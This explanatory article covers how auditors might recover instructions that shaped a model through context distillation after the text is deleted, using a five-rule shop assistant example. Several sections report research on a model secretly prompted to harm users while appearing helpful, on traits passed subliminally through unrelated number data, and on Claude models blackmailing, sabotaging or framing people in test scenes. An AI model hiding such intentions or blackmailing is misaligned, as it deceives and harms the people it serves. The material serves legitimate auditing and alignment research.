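# Recovering the instructions a language model was trained on after they have been deleted

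## What the auditor is looking for

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, then usually train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. This second step, called fine-tuning, can turn the model into a chatbot or a customer-service assistant. Both steps change the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) it uses to compute the probabilities.

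Developers also steer models with written instructions. A system prompt is text placed before a conversation to instruct the model how to behave in it. A constitution, or model specification, is usually a longer document that sets out the principles a developer wants its model to follow everywhere. In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, Chan (2026) distinguishes a system prompt, which is given to the model as input, from a specification, which describes intended behavior and may or may not be given to the model.

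A text can shape a model through training even if the model doesn't have the text in front of it during conversations. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude models use the constitution to write practice conversations, write answers that accord with it and rank possible answers, and that all of this material can be used to train later models. Here "rulebook" means any written instructions that shaped training data, whatever their author called them. The question is whether an outsider can recover the rules after the text has been deleted.

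### A shop assistant with five rules

Suppose an online shop wants an assistant for its customer chat. Its staff write this rulebook:

1. Never name competitors.
2. Prefer the shop's own brand if its price is within 10% of the alternative.
3. Refund up to £50 without questions.
4. Pass the customer to a human if the customer mentions a lawyer.
5. Be brief, except on safety.

The staff put the rulebook in the system prompt of one model, the teacher, and collect its conversations. They then remove the rulebook from those conversations and fine-tune a second model, the student, on them, a procedure called context distillation. Afterward they delete the rulebook file. The auditor who later examines the student could be a consumer regulator or the shop's new engineering team, which has inherited an assistant that nobody can explain.

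Two features of the rulebook will make the auditor's job harder. Customers mention a lawyer in only 1 conversation in 2,000, so rule 4 rarely applies. Rules 2 and 5 can also conflict. For example, a customer might ask for a heater for a child's bedroom. The own-brand heater costs £42 and another brand's costs £40, so rule 2 favors the own brand. But only the other heater switches itself off when it falls over. The exception in rule 5 calls for a full answer about safety, which would steer the customer to the other heater. The staff never wrote down which rule takes priority.

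Professionally written rulebooks have the same defect. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) expect the document to be "unclear, underspecified, or even contradictory in certain cases", and ask the model to follow its spirit in those cases. Five rules make only ten pairs to check for conflicts, but according to Chan, the Model Spec, OpenAI's published specification for its models, has more than 800 potential conflicts between pairs of principles.

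### Why the text may be missing

Even when the instructions have not been deleted, the auditor often has no access to them. Future of Life Institute's *Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) compared eight developers and found no detailed specification available from six of them: Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. A published specification can also be incomplete. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the public document does not record every internal policy distinction. Anthropic released its current constitution in January 2026, after a user had got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a document of this kind (Willison, *Claude's new constitution*, 2026).

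System prompts are no easier to obtain. According to Chan, as of March 2026 xAI and Anthropic provided the prompts for their chat products, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not. But Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) cites a report that Anthropic's published version omits the descriptions of the tools available to the model.

Regulation helps only some auditors. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving the EU's AI Office a specification of each high-risk model, including its principles, how it should prioritize them, the topics it should refuse and the system prompt. Chan thinks the code is unlikely to cover the prompts of businesses that build on somebody else's model in general, since the model's provider cannot foresee those prompts before release. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* leaves open whether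 these businesses should publish specifications of their own. Only the shop would probably have its five rules on file.

### Four meanings of recovery

"The rules" can mean what the staff wrote, what the student learned, or what the student reports about itself, and these can all differ. For example, staff may have written a £50 limit for refunds, but if the teacher sometimes exceeded it, the student may have learned to approve £60 refunds. When asked about its policy, the student may reply that it always checks the receipt first. OpenAI gives reasons to expect the written rules and the learned ones to differ even in careful work. Training can teach behavior that conflicts with the specification, and a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

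An auditor trying to recover the rulebook needs to decide what would count as success. The target could be at least four things: the rulebook's original wording, the same principles in different words, any set of rules that predicts the student's behavior, or the rules that cause that behavior.

The narrowest aim is to recover the exact wording. An auditor with a saved copy can easily score an attempt by counting how much of the text comes back in order. This matters when the exact text is evidence, such as in a dispute over who copied whose prompt. But it is a poor measure of understanding. "Will not mention other retailers" shares no words with rule 1 but keeps almost all of its meaning. A perfect copy also reveals little about the student. Suppose the shop trained the student on 1,000 conversations, and one conversation in 2,000 involves a lawyer. The chance that none of the 1,000 involved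 a lawyer is (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000, or about 61%. If none did, the student never saw an example of rule 4, but a former employee with the old file could still supply the rule word for word.

For principles in other words, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, supply a usable score. A judge (in practice another language model, which they calibrated against human annotators) decides whether an item on the recovered list means the same as an item on the true list. Two fractions follow:

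- coverage = true instructions with a match on the recovered list ÷ all true instructions
- hallucination rate = recovered items with no match on the true list ÷ all recovered items

Suppose the shop's auditor reports that the assistant avoids mentioning other retailers, recommends own-brand goods that cost up to 10% more, refunds £50 or less on request, keeps answers short unless someone could get hurt, and apologizes before anything else. Coverage is 4 out of 5 because the lawyer rule is missing. The hallucination rate is 1 out of 5 because nobody wrote a rule about apologies. Gressel and colleagues subtract 0.4 times the hallucination rate from the coverage, with a further penalty for lists that are much too long or too short. The auditor's list would score 0.8 − 0.08 = 0.72 out of 1. They weight omissions more heavily because a missed covert instruction goes unnoticed, whereas a human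 reader can see a false item and question it. In their experiments, the instructions were still in the prompt while the model wrote its answer, and their method read them from the model's internal activity. The same scoring works for a deleted rulebook, but the method may not succeed as often there.

Both of these scores require the original text, so only researchers who wrote the rulebook, trained the student and kept a copy can compute them. A real auditor can instead test how well the recovered rules predict the student's behavior. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of this for data in which someone chose between two responses. The measure, reconstruction accuracy, is the share of new comparisons on which a list of principles, applied by some procedure, picks the preferred response. For the shop, the auditor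 would use the recovered rules to predict which of two replies the student will give, and count how often the prediction is correct.

A bad list can still give accurate forecasts. If it omits rule 4, its forecasts can be right in 1,999 conversations out of 2,000, with the one failure in the place a regulator would look first. Clifford and colleagues also report that different discovery procedures can produce lists that reconstruct choices equally well but differ substantially in content.

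An auditor could also recover all five of the shop's principles, with no hallucinated ones, and still be unable to predict what happens to the customer who wants a heater, because the list doesn't specify how to turn the principles into a decision. Clifford and colleagues held the principles fixed and changed only the procedure for applying them. In one version, a language model read the whole list and chose a response. In the other, each applicable principle counted as one vote and the majority won. The two procedures picked the same response 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

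Much the same thing happens with a real specification. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models several hundred thousand generated requests that force a choice between two values. Five were OpenAI models trained to comply with the same Model Spec, yet these five diverged sharply on 26,295 scenarios. The models also differ in size and training, so gaps in the text cannot fully explain the divergence. But when three of the twelve models judged whether the OpenAI models' answers complied with the specification, each pair of judges agreed only about 70% of the time, which suggests that the wording leaves considerable room for interpretation.

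If the student reliably recommends the safer heater when a customer asks, then "safety beats own brand" is a true description of the student, even though it was never in the rulebook. An auditor who reports it would lose marks under a strict comparison with the written text. Gressel and colleagues would be more lenient, since they do not penalize an unwritten instruction that has clear support in the prompt, the context or the model's output. The right score depends on whether the auditor was trying to find the shop's intentions or the student's behavior.

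The last thing the auditor is looking for is cause. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), the philosopher W. V. Quine distinguishes rules that fit behavior from rules that guide it. He imagines Danish schoolboys learning English from two different grammars that permit exactly the same sentences. The boys all end up sounding alike, so both grammars fit every boy's speech, but each grammar guides only the half who studied it. Fitting requires only a true description, whereas "guiding is a matter of cause and effect."

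Rule 2 has a twin of this kind. "Recommend the own brand if it costs at most 10% more than the other" and "recommend the other brand only if it is more than one-eleventh cheaper than ours" give the same verdict for every pair of prices. No customer conversation could reveal which of them the student's weights implement, so for most purposes the auditor can ignore the difference. Rules that agree on everything the auditor sampled but differ elsewhere are more serious. "Never name competitors" and "name no company that is absent from our website" look identical as long as customers ask only about products. But if a customer asks which courier will bring the parcel, the first rule allows the model to name the courier, while the second forbids it if the courier isn't on the website.

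Instructions given without reasons make this sort of divergence more likely. Askell and colleagues give the example of an airline whose system prompt forbids its assistant to discuss the current weather. A new employee would guess that the airline wants to avoid seeming to give authoritative advice on delays. A student model that sees only the resulting conversations might learn to avoid discussing the weather, or it might learn to avoid anything that sounds like a forecast of delays, in which case it would also refuse to discuss a strike at the airport. Askell and colleagues also worry that a model taught always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even where that does the person no good, might come to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. They present this as a risk, not a measured result, but if it happened, a trait that nobody wrote down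 would be causing the model's behavior.

To score a claim about cause, the auditor has to intervene, changing one thing and checking whether the behavior changes as the proposed rule implies. If the alternative is a £40 heater, the recommendation should flip when the own-brand price passes £44, but not when the auditor changes only the color. With access to the weights, the auditor can also suppress the internal activity that supposedly implements the rule and check whether the own-brand preference disappears while everything else stays the same. Quine set a stricter standard, on which a rule guides only someone who knows it and can state it. He also considered asking native speakers which grammar they use, but thought this circular because nobody had yet explained what the question meant. Asking the student whether it avoids naming competitors doesn't have that problem, because the question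 is clear, but the answer may not be true.

### What the auditor may hold

Which of these aims is realistic depends on the evidence available. At minimum, the auditor has black-box access, which means seeing only the student's sampled outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the weakest form of access to a trained model and argues that every audit should have at least that much, because it yields evidence about the system actually in use. How much the auditor can learn from outputs depends heavily on who chooses the inputs. An auditor who only reads logs of ordinary traffic needs about 6,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one that mentions a lawyer, while an auditor who can write to the student needs one message, provided they think to mention a lawyer.

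Token probabilities give the auditor more information than an output, which is a single sample, because they show every token the student might have written at that point and how likely each one was. The auditor can supply the beginning of a reply, such as "You could also try", and see how much probability the student gives to the names of other shops, even if it never writes one.

An auditor who has the weights has white-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) says this allows stronger attacks, closer interpretation of the model's internal workings, and fine-tuning. Signatories to the EU code must give "adequate access" to the outside evaluators who assess their models for systemic risk. The examples quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) include internal activations and logits,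 the raw scores behind the token probabilities. These provisions concern the largest models and the gravest risks, so nobody is obliged to give the auditor of a shop the same access.

The auditor can compare the student with the starting model, which is the student before distillation. Many chatbots are already brief, and some would pass a legal threat to a human without being told to. If the starting model does these things too, the student's brevity is not evidence for rule 5, and its caution about lawyers is not evidence for rule 4. The shop cannot prevent this comparison if it built on a model with public weights and the auditor knows which one.

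The training transcripts come closest to the missing text. A search for "lawyer" and "solicitor" would turn up any cases of rule 4 in minutes. But transcripts record what the teacher did, and the student may have learned something different from them. Transcripts are also hard to get. Casper and colleagues class training data, along with code and internal documentation, as "outside-the-box" access, which is separate from access to the model. Developers are often reluctant to disclose even much less than this. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

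## How instructions pass into a model's weights

The shop's staff can train the student to follow five rules without showing it the rules. Call the rulebook s, a customer's message x and the teacher's reply y. Training adjusts the student's weights so that y becomes more probable when the student is given only x. After enough messages, the student answers roughly as if the rulebook were in its prompt, and the shop no longer pays to process the rulebook in every conversation.

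The student often begins as a copy of the teacher, with identical weights, so everything it learns comes from the difference between their inputs. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) contrasts this setup with older kinds of distillation, in which a model imitates a different model.

### What the training minimizes

Training works by reducing a number called the loss. In context distillation, the loss is

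average over x of D( π_T(y|x,s) ‖ π_S(y|x) )

where π_T(y|x,s) is the probability the teacher gives to reply y after reading the message and the rulebook, and π_S(y|x) is the probability the student gives it after reading only the message. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

D = Σ_y π_T(y|x,s) × log [ π_T(y|x,s) / π_S(y|x) ]

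The divergence is zero if the teacher and student assign the same probability to every reply, and it grows when the student assigns a low probability to a reply the teacher is likely to write. Nobody can list every possible reply, so developers compute the divergence one token at a time and average over the reply, as Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues describe in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024).

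Suppose a customer finds a kettle too expensive, and the reply so far is "You could also try". With the rulebook in its context, the teacher gives the next word a 90% probability of being "our", 9% of being "a" and 1% of being the name of a rival shop. The untrained student gives them 50%, 20% and 30%. The divergence at this token is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.09 × ln(0.09/0.2) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.3), or about 0.42. If training moves the student to 85%, 10% and 5%, the divergence falls to about 0.03. The calculation doesn't include Rule 1 itself, so the student learns only that certain words have become less likely in certain places.

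A student that begins as a copy of the teacher already agrees with it at any token where the rulebook does not affect the teacher's output, so training has nothing to correct there. A rule therefore affects the student's weights through the messages on which it changes the teacher's behavior. Snell and colleagues found a similar pattern when they distilled explanations of why some answers to a task are right and others wrong. The more the explanations helped the model on a task while they were in the prompt, the more distillation tended to improve its performance on that task (a correlation of 0.75).

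Rule 4 affects replies only when a customer mentions a lawyer. Staff who noticed this could invent messages in which angry customers mention lawyers and add them to the training set. An auditor would then be wrong to assume that the rule applied as rarely in the student's training data as it does with real customers.

Developers can train the student to match the teacher in several ways. Training on the teacher's replies takes the fewest resources. The loss at each token is then −log of the probability the student gave to the token the teacher chose. Averaged over many replies, this equals the divergence plus a constant that the student cannot affect (the teacher's own unpredictability), so with unlimited data the same student minimizes both. With limited data, the student gets much less information from replies. One reply containing "our" doesn't show whether the rival's name had a 1% chance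 or a 9% chance. Kujanpää and colleagues add that training on a single correct token pushes the student toward certainty even where it already agreed with the teacher, which can damage what it knew before.

A developer who can see the teacher's token probabilities can train the student to match them directly. One position is then enough to teach the student that the rival's name is very unlikely, even though the name never appears in the transcript. A vocabulary can have 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, and storing a probability for each one at every position takes a lot of memory, so Snell and colleagues approximated each distribution with 100 sampled tokens.

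Distillation can also use the student's own replies. The teacher, with the rulebook in its context, computes probabilities for the next token at each point in the student's reply. Suppose the student begins "The same kettle is cheaper at". The teacher would rarely write that, so its own replies don't show how to recover from it, but its probabilities at this point show the student how to continue. *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites two methods from 2026 that train this way. The transcripts could badly mislead an auditor who found them without the teacher's probabilities, since the early ones would show the assistant naming competitors.

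### From one long prompt to trained teachers

The procedure dates from at least 2021, when a team at Anthropic described it in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Their prompt was 4,600 words of example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They placed it before samples of ordinary text and of questions and answers from the website Stack Exchange, ran a model with 52 billion weights over the result, and stored the 50 most probable tokens at each position with their probabilities. They then fine-tuned models of every size to match those probabilities without the prompt, grouping all other tokens into a fifty-first category. The prompted model wrote no replies, so anyone who later recovered the training text would have found web pages and Stack Exchange posts. The prompt influenced the training data only through the stored probabilities.

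Snell and colleagues tested whether a model could absorb written task instructions. The teacher received a description of a task, two good examples and two bad ones, while the student received only the raw input. They scored answers with Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale up to 100. Averaged over ten tasks, the student scored 9.0 before distillation, because its input didn't include the task description, and 34.7 afterward. The teacher scored 43.4, so distillation closed about three-quarters of the gap, and the student needed 11.1 times fewer tokens. The remaining quarter also matters for recovery, because it shows that some of the instructions' effect can be lost even when a developer distills them deliberately and tests the student on the same tasks.

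Much of the recent work uses the same method to distill documents that a model should know. *RoDeL* (Yan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form, in which the base model stays frozen and the distilled text goes into an adapter, a small set of added weights that begins at zero. It lists losses on sampled tokens and on full probabilities as common choices. RoDeL's own method also trains the teacher, rewarding it for answers from which the student learns well. If the shop did this with its rulebook, the teacher's transcripts would no longer simply show how a model behaves when it reads five rules, because training would also have shaped them to help the student learn.

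A real shop would also revise its rules, and training on each new version may erase what the model learned from earlier ones. Zheng and colleagues distilled a series of texts into a single adapter and tested a small model with questions about stories. The model scored 26.5 on Rouge-L with the adapter matched to the right story, but only 6.1 with the adapter from the end of the series, which was worse than the 12.3 it scored with no adapter. Those texts were full of facts, and a model might retain more of a rulebook whose second edition repeats most of the first. Still, an auditor who reconstructs rules from a student trained on several rulebooks in turn may recover mostly the latest one.

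### Whether the student ever produced the rules' wording

The loss covers only the tokens the student has to produce. How the developer built the training data determines whether those tokens include the rulebook's own words.

If the training data contain only answers, the wording of the instructions is mostly absent. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 406* gives a small example. Given about 245 words of rules for identifying languages, a teacher model labels 12 sentences. A student model then trains on the sentences and labels without the rules. Each training example is 23 to 33 tokens long, but only the five tokens that spell out "Final Answer" and a two-letter code count toward the loss. None of these 60 tokens in total states a rule, so the training teaches the student (more or less) to apply the rules but not to state them.

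Longer answers can repeat some of an instruction's wording. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) added instructions to system prompts while sampling replies from Anthropic's Claude, then removed the instructions before training. One instruction called for "operating transparently within established societal rules and norms" and described the model as deeply opposed to deception. A reply sampled under it contains the sentence "I am explicitly opposed to deception and must operate transparently within established rules". Much of the instruction's phrasing therefore remained in the transcript after the instruction was deleted, and the student learned to reproduce it.

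Deliberative alignment puts the rules into the training text on purpose. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2024 for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes a version in which a strong model receives a request with the safety policies for that type, then writes out its reasoning and a final reply. A weaker model, the student, then learns from the reasoning and the reply. The shop's student would learn to write something like "the customer has mentioned a solicitor, and the policy is to pass such cases to a human" before passing the customer on.

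So this student does practice stating rules, but only those that its training requests brought up. *STAR-1* (2025) is an open attempt at the same thing. Its policies cover eight categories of harm and draw on the published usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The researchers sorted 41,000 harmful instructions into these categories before collecting reasoning and answers. They had to write their own policies because earlier studies had released neither concrete policies nor data. Without those, outsiders cannot check how closely the reasoning in the original work follows the original policy text.

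The auditor also needs the student to keep writing out its reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. A student with that ability could apply a policy without ever quoting it, even if it had learned to quote it.

Synthetic document fine-tuning gives the student by far the most exposure to the wording. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write documents about its constitution, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, with the constitution in its context. They instructed it to quote the constitution directly wherever a real document of that type would. The corpus grew to more than 300 million tokens, so a model trained on it had to predict the constitution's sentences repeatedly in many settings. The corpus also included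 fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. Quotations would have been out of place in these stories, so they could teach the conduct without the wording.

When Kutasov and colleagues turned the documents into chats in which the assistant answers a user's questions about its values, the resulting models recalled the constitution less accurately. Their explanation is that a model learns facts from documents during pretraining, whereas a chat full of unfamiliar claims may teach it that the assistant makes things up.

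A model that can recite its constitution doesn't necessarily follow it, but Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled more of the constitution also did better on open-ended questions about values and resorted to blackmail less often in a fictional test. Training on documents and stories together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. However, the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. This gap persisted after further training on good replies, and was present even in Claude Opus 4.5. An auditor who asks about "Claude" may therefore get an accurate account of the constitution from a model that describes itself differently.

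In the last route, the student trains on descriptions of itself. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of eleven personas, including a humorous, a loving and a malicious assistant. A teacher with the constitution in its system prompt answered a set of requests, and the student answered the same requests without it. Training then made the teacher's answers more probable relative to the student's own. These first steps are a form of context distillation on answers.

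Next, the researchers used ten prompts to have the distilled model reflect on its own character, for instance by writing a long biography of itself, and collected 1,000 responses to each. They added 2,000 conversations between the model and itself, and trained the model on all 12,000 texts. One biography, from a version of Meta's Llama trained to be nonchalant, lists "eight guiding principles", beginning with an easy-going nature. Maiya and colleagues call such texts restatements of the constitution, and training on them gives the model practice in stating its rules in its own words.

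These restatements can also contain rules that nobody wrote. Maiya and colleagues wanted the model to generate finer details of its character that go beyond the constitution, and then to learn them. Once the model has learned such a detail, it is a real feature of the model, but an auditor would be wrong to report it as part of the constitution.

The extra stage makes the character more stable. In one test, the untrained model wrote the first reply in a conversation, and the trained model had to continue after the request "Tell me more". A classifier then tried to identify the persona from the continuation. Its F1 score (maximum 1) rose from 0.79 with distillation alone to 0.95 with the self-descriptions for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Alibaba's Qwen and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Google's Gemma. This helps an auditor who works from behavior, because the learned rules show up even in conversations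 that started out of character. It is also encouraging that the loving constitution left a similar pattern in all three models. The average correlation between their rankings of about 150 character traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student model can learn something from a teacher model's outputs that an auditor could not detect by reading them. They named this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. A system prompt tells the teacher that it is obsessed with cats. The teacher then continues sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982", and the student trains on the sequences. Although the data never mention cats, the student sometimes names the cat as its favorite animal, and even produces replies like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

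This fits how the loss works. The prompt about cats slightly changes the teacher's probabilities for numbers, and training on those numbers moves the student toward the changed probabilities. If the student shares the teacher's starting weights, this training may also shift its preference for cats, because the numbers and the preference are linked in the same way in both models. Those links differ in a student built from a different model, so the same numbers need not have the same effect. Maiya and colleagues likewise describe the effect as holding between models derived from the same pretrained model, and they cite Cloud and colleagues as one reason for training a model on its own self-descriptions.

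The effect is not universal. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also showed it in a 7-billion-weight Qwen model. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) showed it in a small Gemma model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, the most common type of adapter. If that is right, the effect may be much weaker in students whose developers retrained all their weights.

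The shop's student meets the main condition for subliminal learning if it began as a copy of the teacher. Suppose the rulebook also contained a sentence about being devoted to the shop's founder, and no customer ever asked about the founder. An auditor searching the transcripts would find nothing, but the sentence might still have affected the student through subliminal learning. The traits shown to pass this way are broad likings, and they pass only sometimes. This doesn't show that an ordinary business rule, with its prices and exceptions, could pass the same way.

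### Where the learned rules depart from the written ones

The student learns from the teacher's outputs, including its mistakes. In the Thinking Machines tutorial, the teacher's written rules are to look for letters specific to Turkish and to check text in Arabic script for letters specific to Urdu. The teacher nevertheless labeled a Turkish sentence as English and an Urdu one as Arabic. The student then labeled 10 of 12 new sentences correctly and mislabeled the other two, one Turkish and one Urdu, in the same way. Thinking Machines attributes this to copying. But the teacher and student were the same small model, which may be weak at these languages, so the test cannot fully separate the two explanations. Either way, an auditor who described this student accurately would write "label Turkish as English", which contradicts the written rules.

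The teacher's quality matters in deliberative alignment too. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* compares teachers of different sizes and finds that the larger ones gave safer answers to the training requests. Two students whose teachers were given the same written policies can therefore learn different standards.

A student can also learn the wrong rule from a teacher that makes no relevant mistake. Snell and colleagues numbered four tasks and trained a student to perform the right task when it saw the number. In one version of the training data, each number always came with the same type of input. The student scored 68% with the correct number, but when the researchers supplied the wrong number, it still performed the task that went with the input 61% of the time. It had learned to recognize the task from the input and largely ignored the number. Mixing the inputs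 across numbers in training reduced the rate of this error from 61% to 16%. Accuracy with the correct number was about the same, at 70%, so an auditor who tested only matching pairs could not have told the two students apart.

Kutasov and colleagues found a similar problem in a much larger model. They built fictional scenes that tempt a model to do something harmful to achieve its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenes, in which the assistant always resisted, lowered the rate only to 15%. When they generated the replies with extra instructions about values in the system prompt, then deleted those instructions before training, the best version lowered the rate to about 3%.

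The assistant resisted temptation in both sets of transcripts, so a list of its actions would be the same for both. The replies sampled with the instructions contained more reasoning about ethics, and Kutasov and colleagues think this is why the two students behaved differently. An auditor who inferred "never blackmail" from either set would describe the data correctly but predict one student's behavior poorly.

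Training on scenes that resembled the test reduced misbehavior on the test but not in a separate automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenes, almost never blackmailed anyone in them but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas produced better results on the audit. It also reduced misbehavior on the test to about 1%, which had otherwise taken about 85 million tokens of test-like scenes. Claude rewrote each answer in these conversations with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When the researchers skipped this rewriting, the misbehavior rate was 19% rather than about 1%.

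A model can learn a rule with conditions that no one would write down. In one test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Lindsey reports that attempts to shape Claude's character still often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Askell and colleagues concede in Claude's constitution that the model's behavior "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

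Training data can contain an instruction that is the opposite of the rule the student learns. Kutasov and colleagues also put the sentence "You stop at nothing to achieve your goals" in the training prompts, before replies in which the assistant behaved very well. They report that this reduced misbehavior further, since the student was learning to behave well under pressure to do the opposite. An auditor who recovered that sentence word for word would badly misjudge the model if they took it for a rule the model had learned.

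## Reconstructing the instructions from outputs alone

An auditor with a copy of the starting model can test a guess about the rulebook by putting the guess in that model's prompt and calculating the probability it gives to the student's replies. The closer the guess is to what the student learned, the higher that probability should be.

### Scoring candidate rulebooks

If the auditor has a list of candidate rulebooks, Bayes' theorem combines the evidence from many conversations:

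P(s | data) ∝ P(s) × ∏ π₀(y_i | x_i, s)

Here s is a candidate rulebook, and P(s) is the probability the auditor assigned to it before seeing any replies. In conversation i, x_i is the customer's message, y_i is the student's reply, and π₀(y_i | x_i, s) is the probability the starting model assigns to that reply with s in its prompt. The symbol ∝ means the auditor still has to scale the results to add up to 1 across the candidates. In practice, adding logarithms is easier than multiplying thousands of tiny probabilities. Natural logarithms are measured in nats.

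Suppose the auditor compares rulebook A, which contains the shop's five rules, with rulebook B, which leaves out rule 2. Many conversations don't involve the shop's own brand, and in those the two rulebooks predict the replies about equally well. Averaged over all conversations, A leads by 0.05 nats, which makes a typical reply about 5% more probable under A than under B. An auditor who began with no preference needs a total lead of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, to reach odds of 100 to 1, which takes about 92 conversations (4.6 ÷ 0.05). An auditor who began by thinking A 1,000 times less plausible than B would need another 138.

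These are averages, and individual replies vary a lot. If the leads follow a bell curve, B would still be ahead after 92 conversations about 6% of the time.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, prove that this kind of scoring would find the true prompt if the data were unlimited. As in distillation, the average loss is a constant plus a divergence, here between the teacher and the starting model with the candidate in its prompt. The divergence is zero for the true prompt. They also extend an earlier proof to show that two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same probabilities, so another candidate would almost never reach zero. The proof assumes that the replies come from the prompted model with no filtering and no adjustment of its probabilities. The shop's auditor has replies from the student, so the proof applies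 exactly only if the distillation was perfect.

In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) tried a version of the method on real models. Amram gave Olmo 3, a chat model with 7 billion weights, a hidden prompt stating that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity, so it should act helpful, harmless and honest. Olmo 3 then answered everyday moral dilemmas, such as what to do after a cashier hands over too much change. Amram removed every answer with a visible sign of the hidden prompt. A base model (one without chatbot training) then scored the remaining answers under two short descriptions, one of an assistant with this secret desire and one of an ordinary assistant.

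Amram measured success by AUC, the chance that answers from the secretly harmful model get a higher score than answers from the ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.62 for single answers and 0.94 for sets of 30. GPT-4.1 was given the same answers and both possible prompts, and reached only 0.48 when asked to identify which prompt had produced them. An auditor who only asks a capable model to read the answers could therefore miss evidence in the probabilities.

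Given 30 answers and six candidate prompts, the base model picked the right prompt 56% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. When the chat model that wrote the answers scored them under the real prompts, ten answers were enough to identify every hidden intention. The shop's auditor would fall between these two cases, since they may have the right starting model but will have to guess the wording of the rules.

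The scores can also overstate the evidence. Amram found that a lead of 1 nat was typically worth only about 0.3 nats of real evidence. If that also held for the shop, the auditor would need about 300 conversations instead of 92. The auditor could correct for this by giving the starting model each candidate in turn, sampling its replies and checking how large a lead that candidate usually gets. Amram found that corrections taken from a different model or pair of candidates did not work.

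Vague candidates cause false alarms. A description of an assistant with an unspecified "hidden intention" scored well on answers from the secretly harmful model, but just as well on answers from a model that Amram had told to love owls. Its score mostly reflected the presence of some system prompt. Amram also had to exclude any candidate that described a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, because the base model gave it the highest probability for almost any chatbot's text. Some candidate always scores highest, even if the true rulebook is not among the candidates.

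### Finding candidates to score

Hu and colleagues built a method called SALVE that generates its own candidate instructions. It needs the weights of a language model, usually the one that generated the data, though unrelated models also worked in one experiment. In place of a system prompt, SALVE inserts 128 adjustable vectors, called a soft prompt, and tunes them until the model predicts the data as well as possible. The vectors do not correspond to any words, so SALVE then prompts the same model to repeat its system prompt. SALVE builds the answer one sentence at a time over 12 rounds. In each round, it samples 16 possible next sentences for each of four drafts and keeps the four new drafts that best help the model predict 256 examples from the data.

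In the main test, a teacher model with a prompt about loving cats, dogs, eagles or owls wrote 10,000 number sequences. SALVE's recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Hu and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini propose prompts over 50 rounds, showing it examples of the data and the scores of its earlier attempts. It never named the animal in 20 runs, and instead wrote prompts about roles such as a "strict numeric puzzle solver". Several methods that search token by token produced gibberish that predicted the data better than the model's default prompt did, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the auditor has found a rule a person could recognize.

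The results were different when the rule was visible in the answers. Hu and colleagues told a teacher to use only the digits 6 and 7, and both GPT-5.4-mini and SALVE recovered this instruction in all five runs. Most of the shop's rules are closer to this case. A capable model that reads enough transcripts could probably suggest a £50 refund limit, and the auditor could then use likelihood scores to compare it with £40 and £60.

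SALVE can add things that were not in the original instructions. One prompt it recovered from data selected to encourage flattery included a warning about being judgmental about carbs. LARGO, an earlier method of the same type, turned one set of owl data into a prompt about the beauty and elegance of cats. Hu and colleagues warn that a single recovered prompt may describe only the strongest effects in a dataset. For the shop, this would make rule 4 the easiest to miss.

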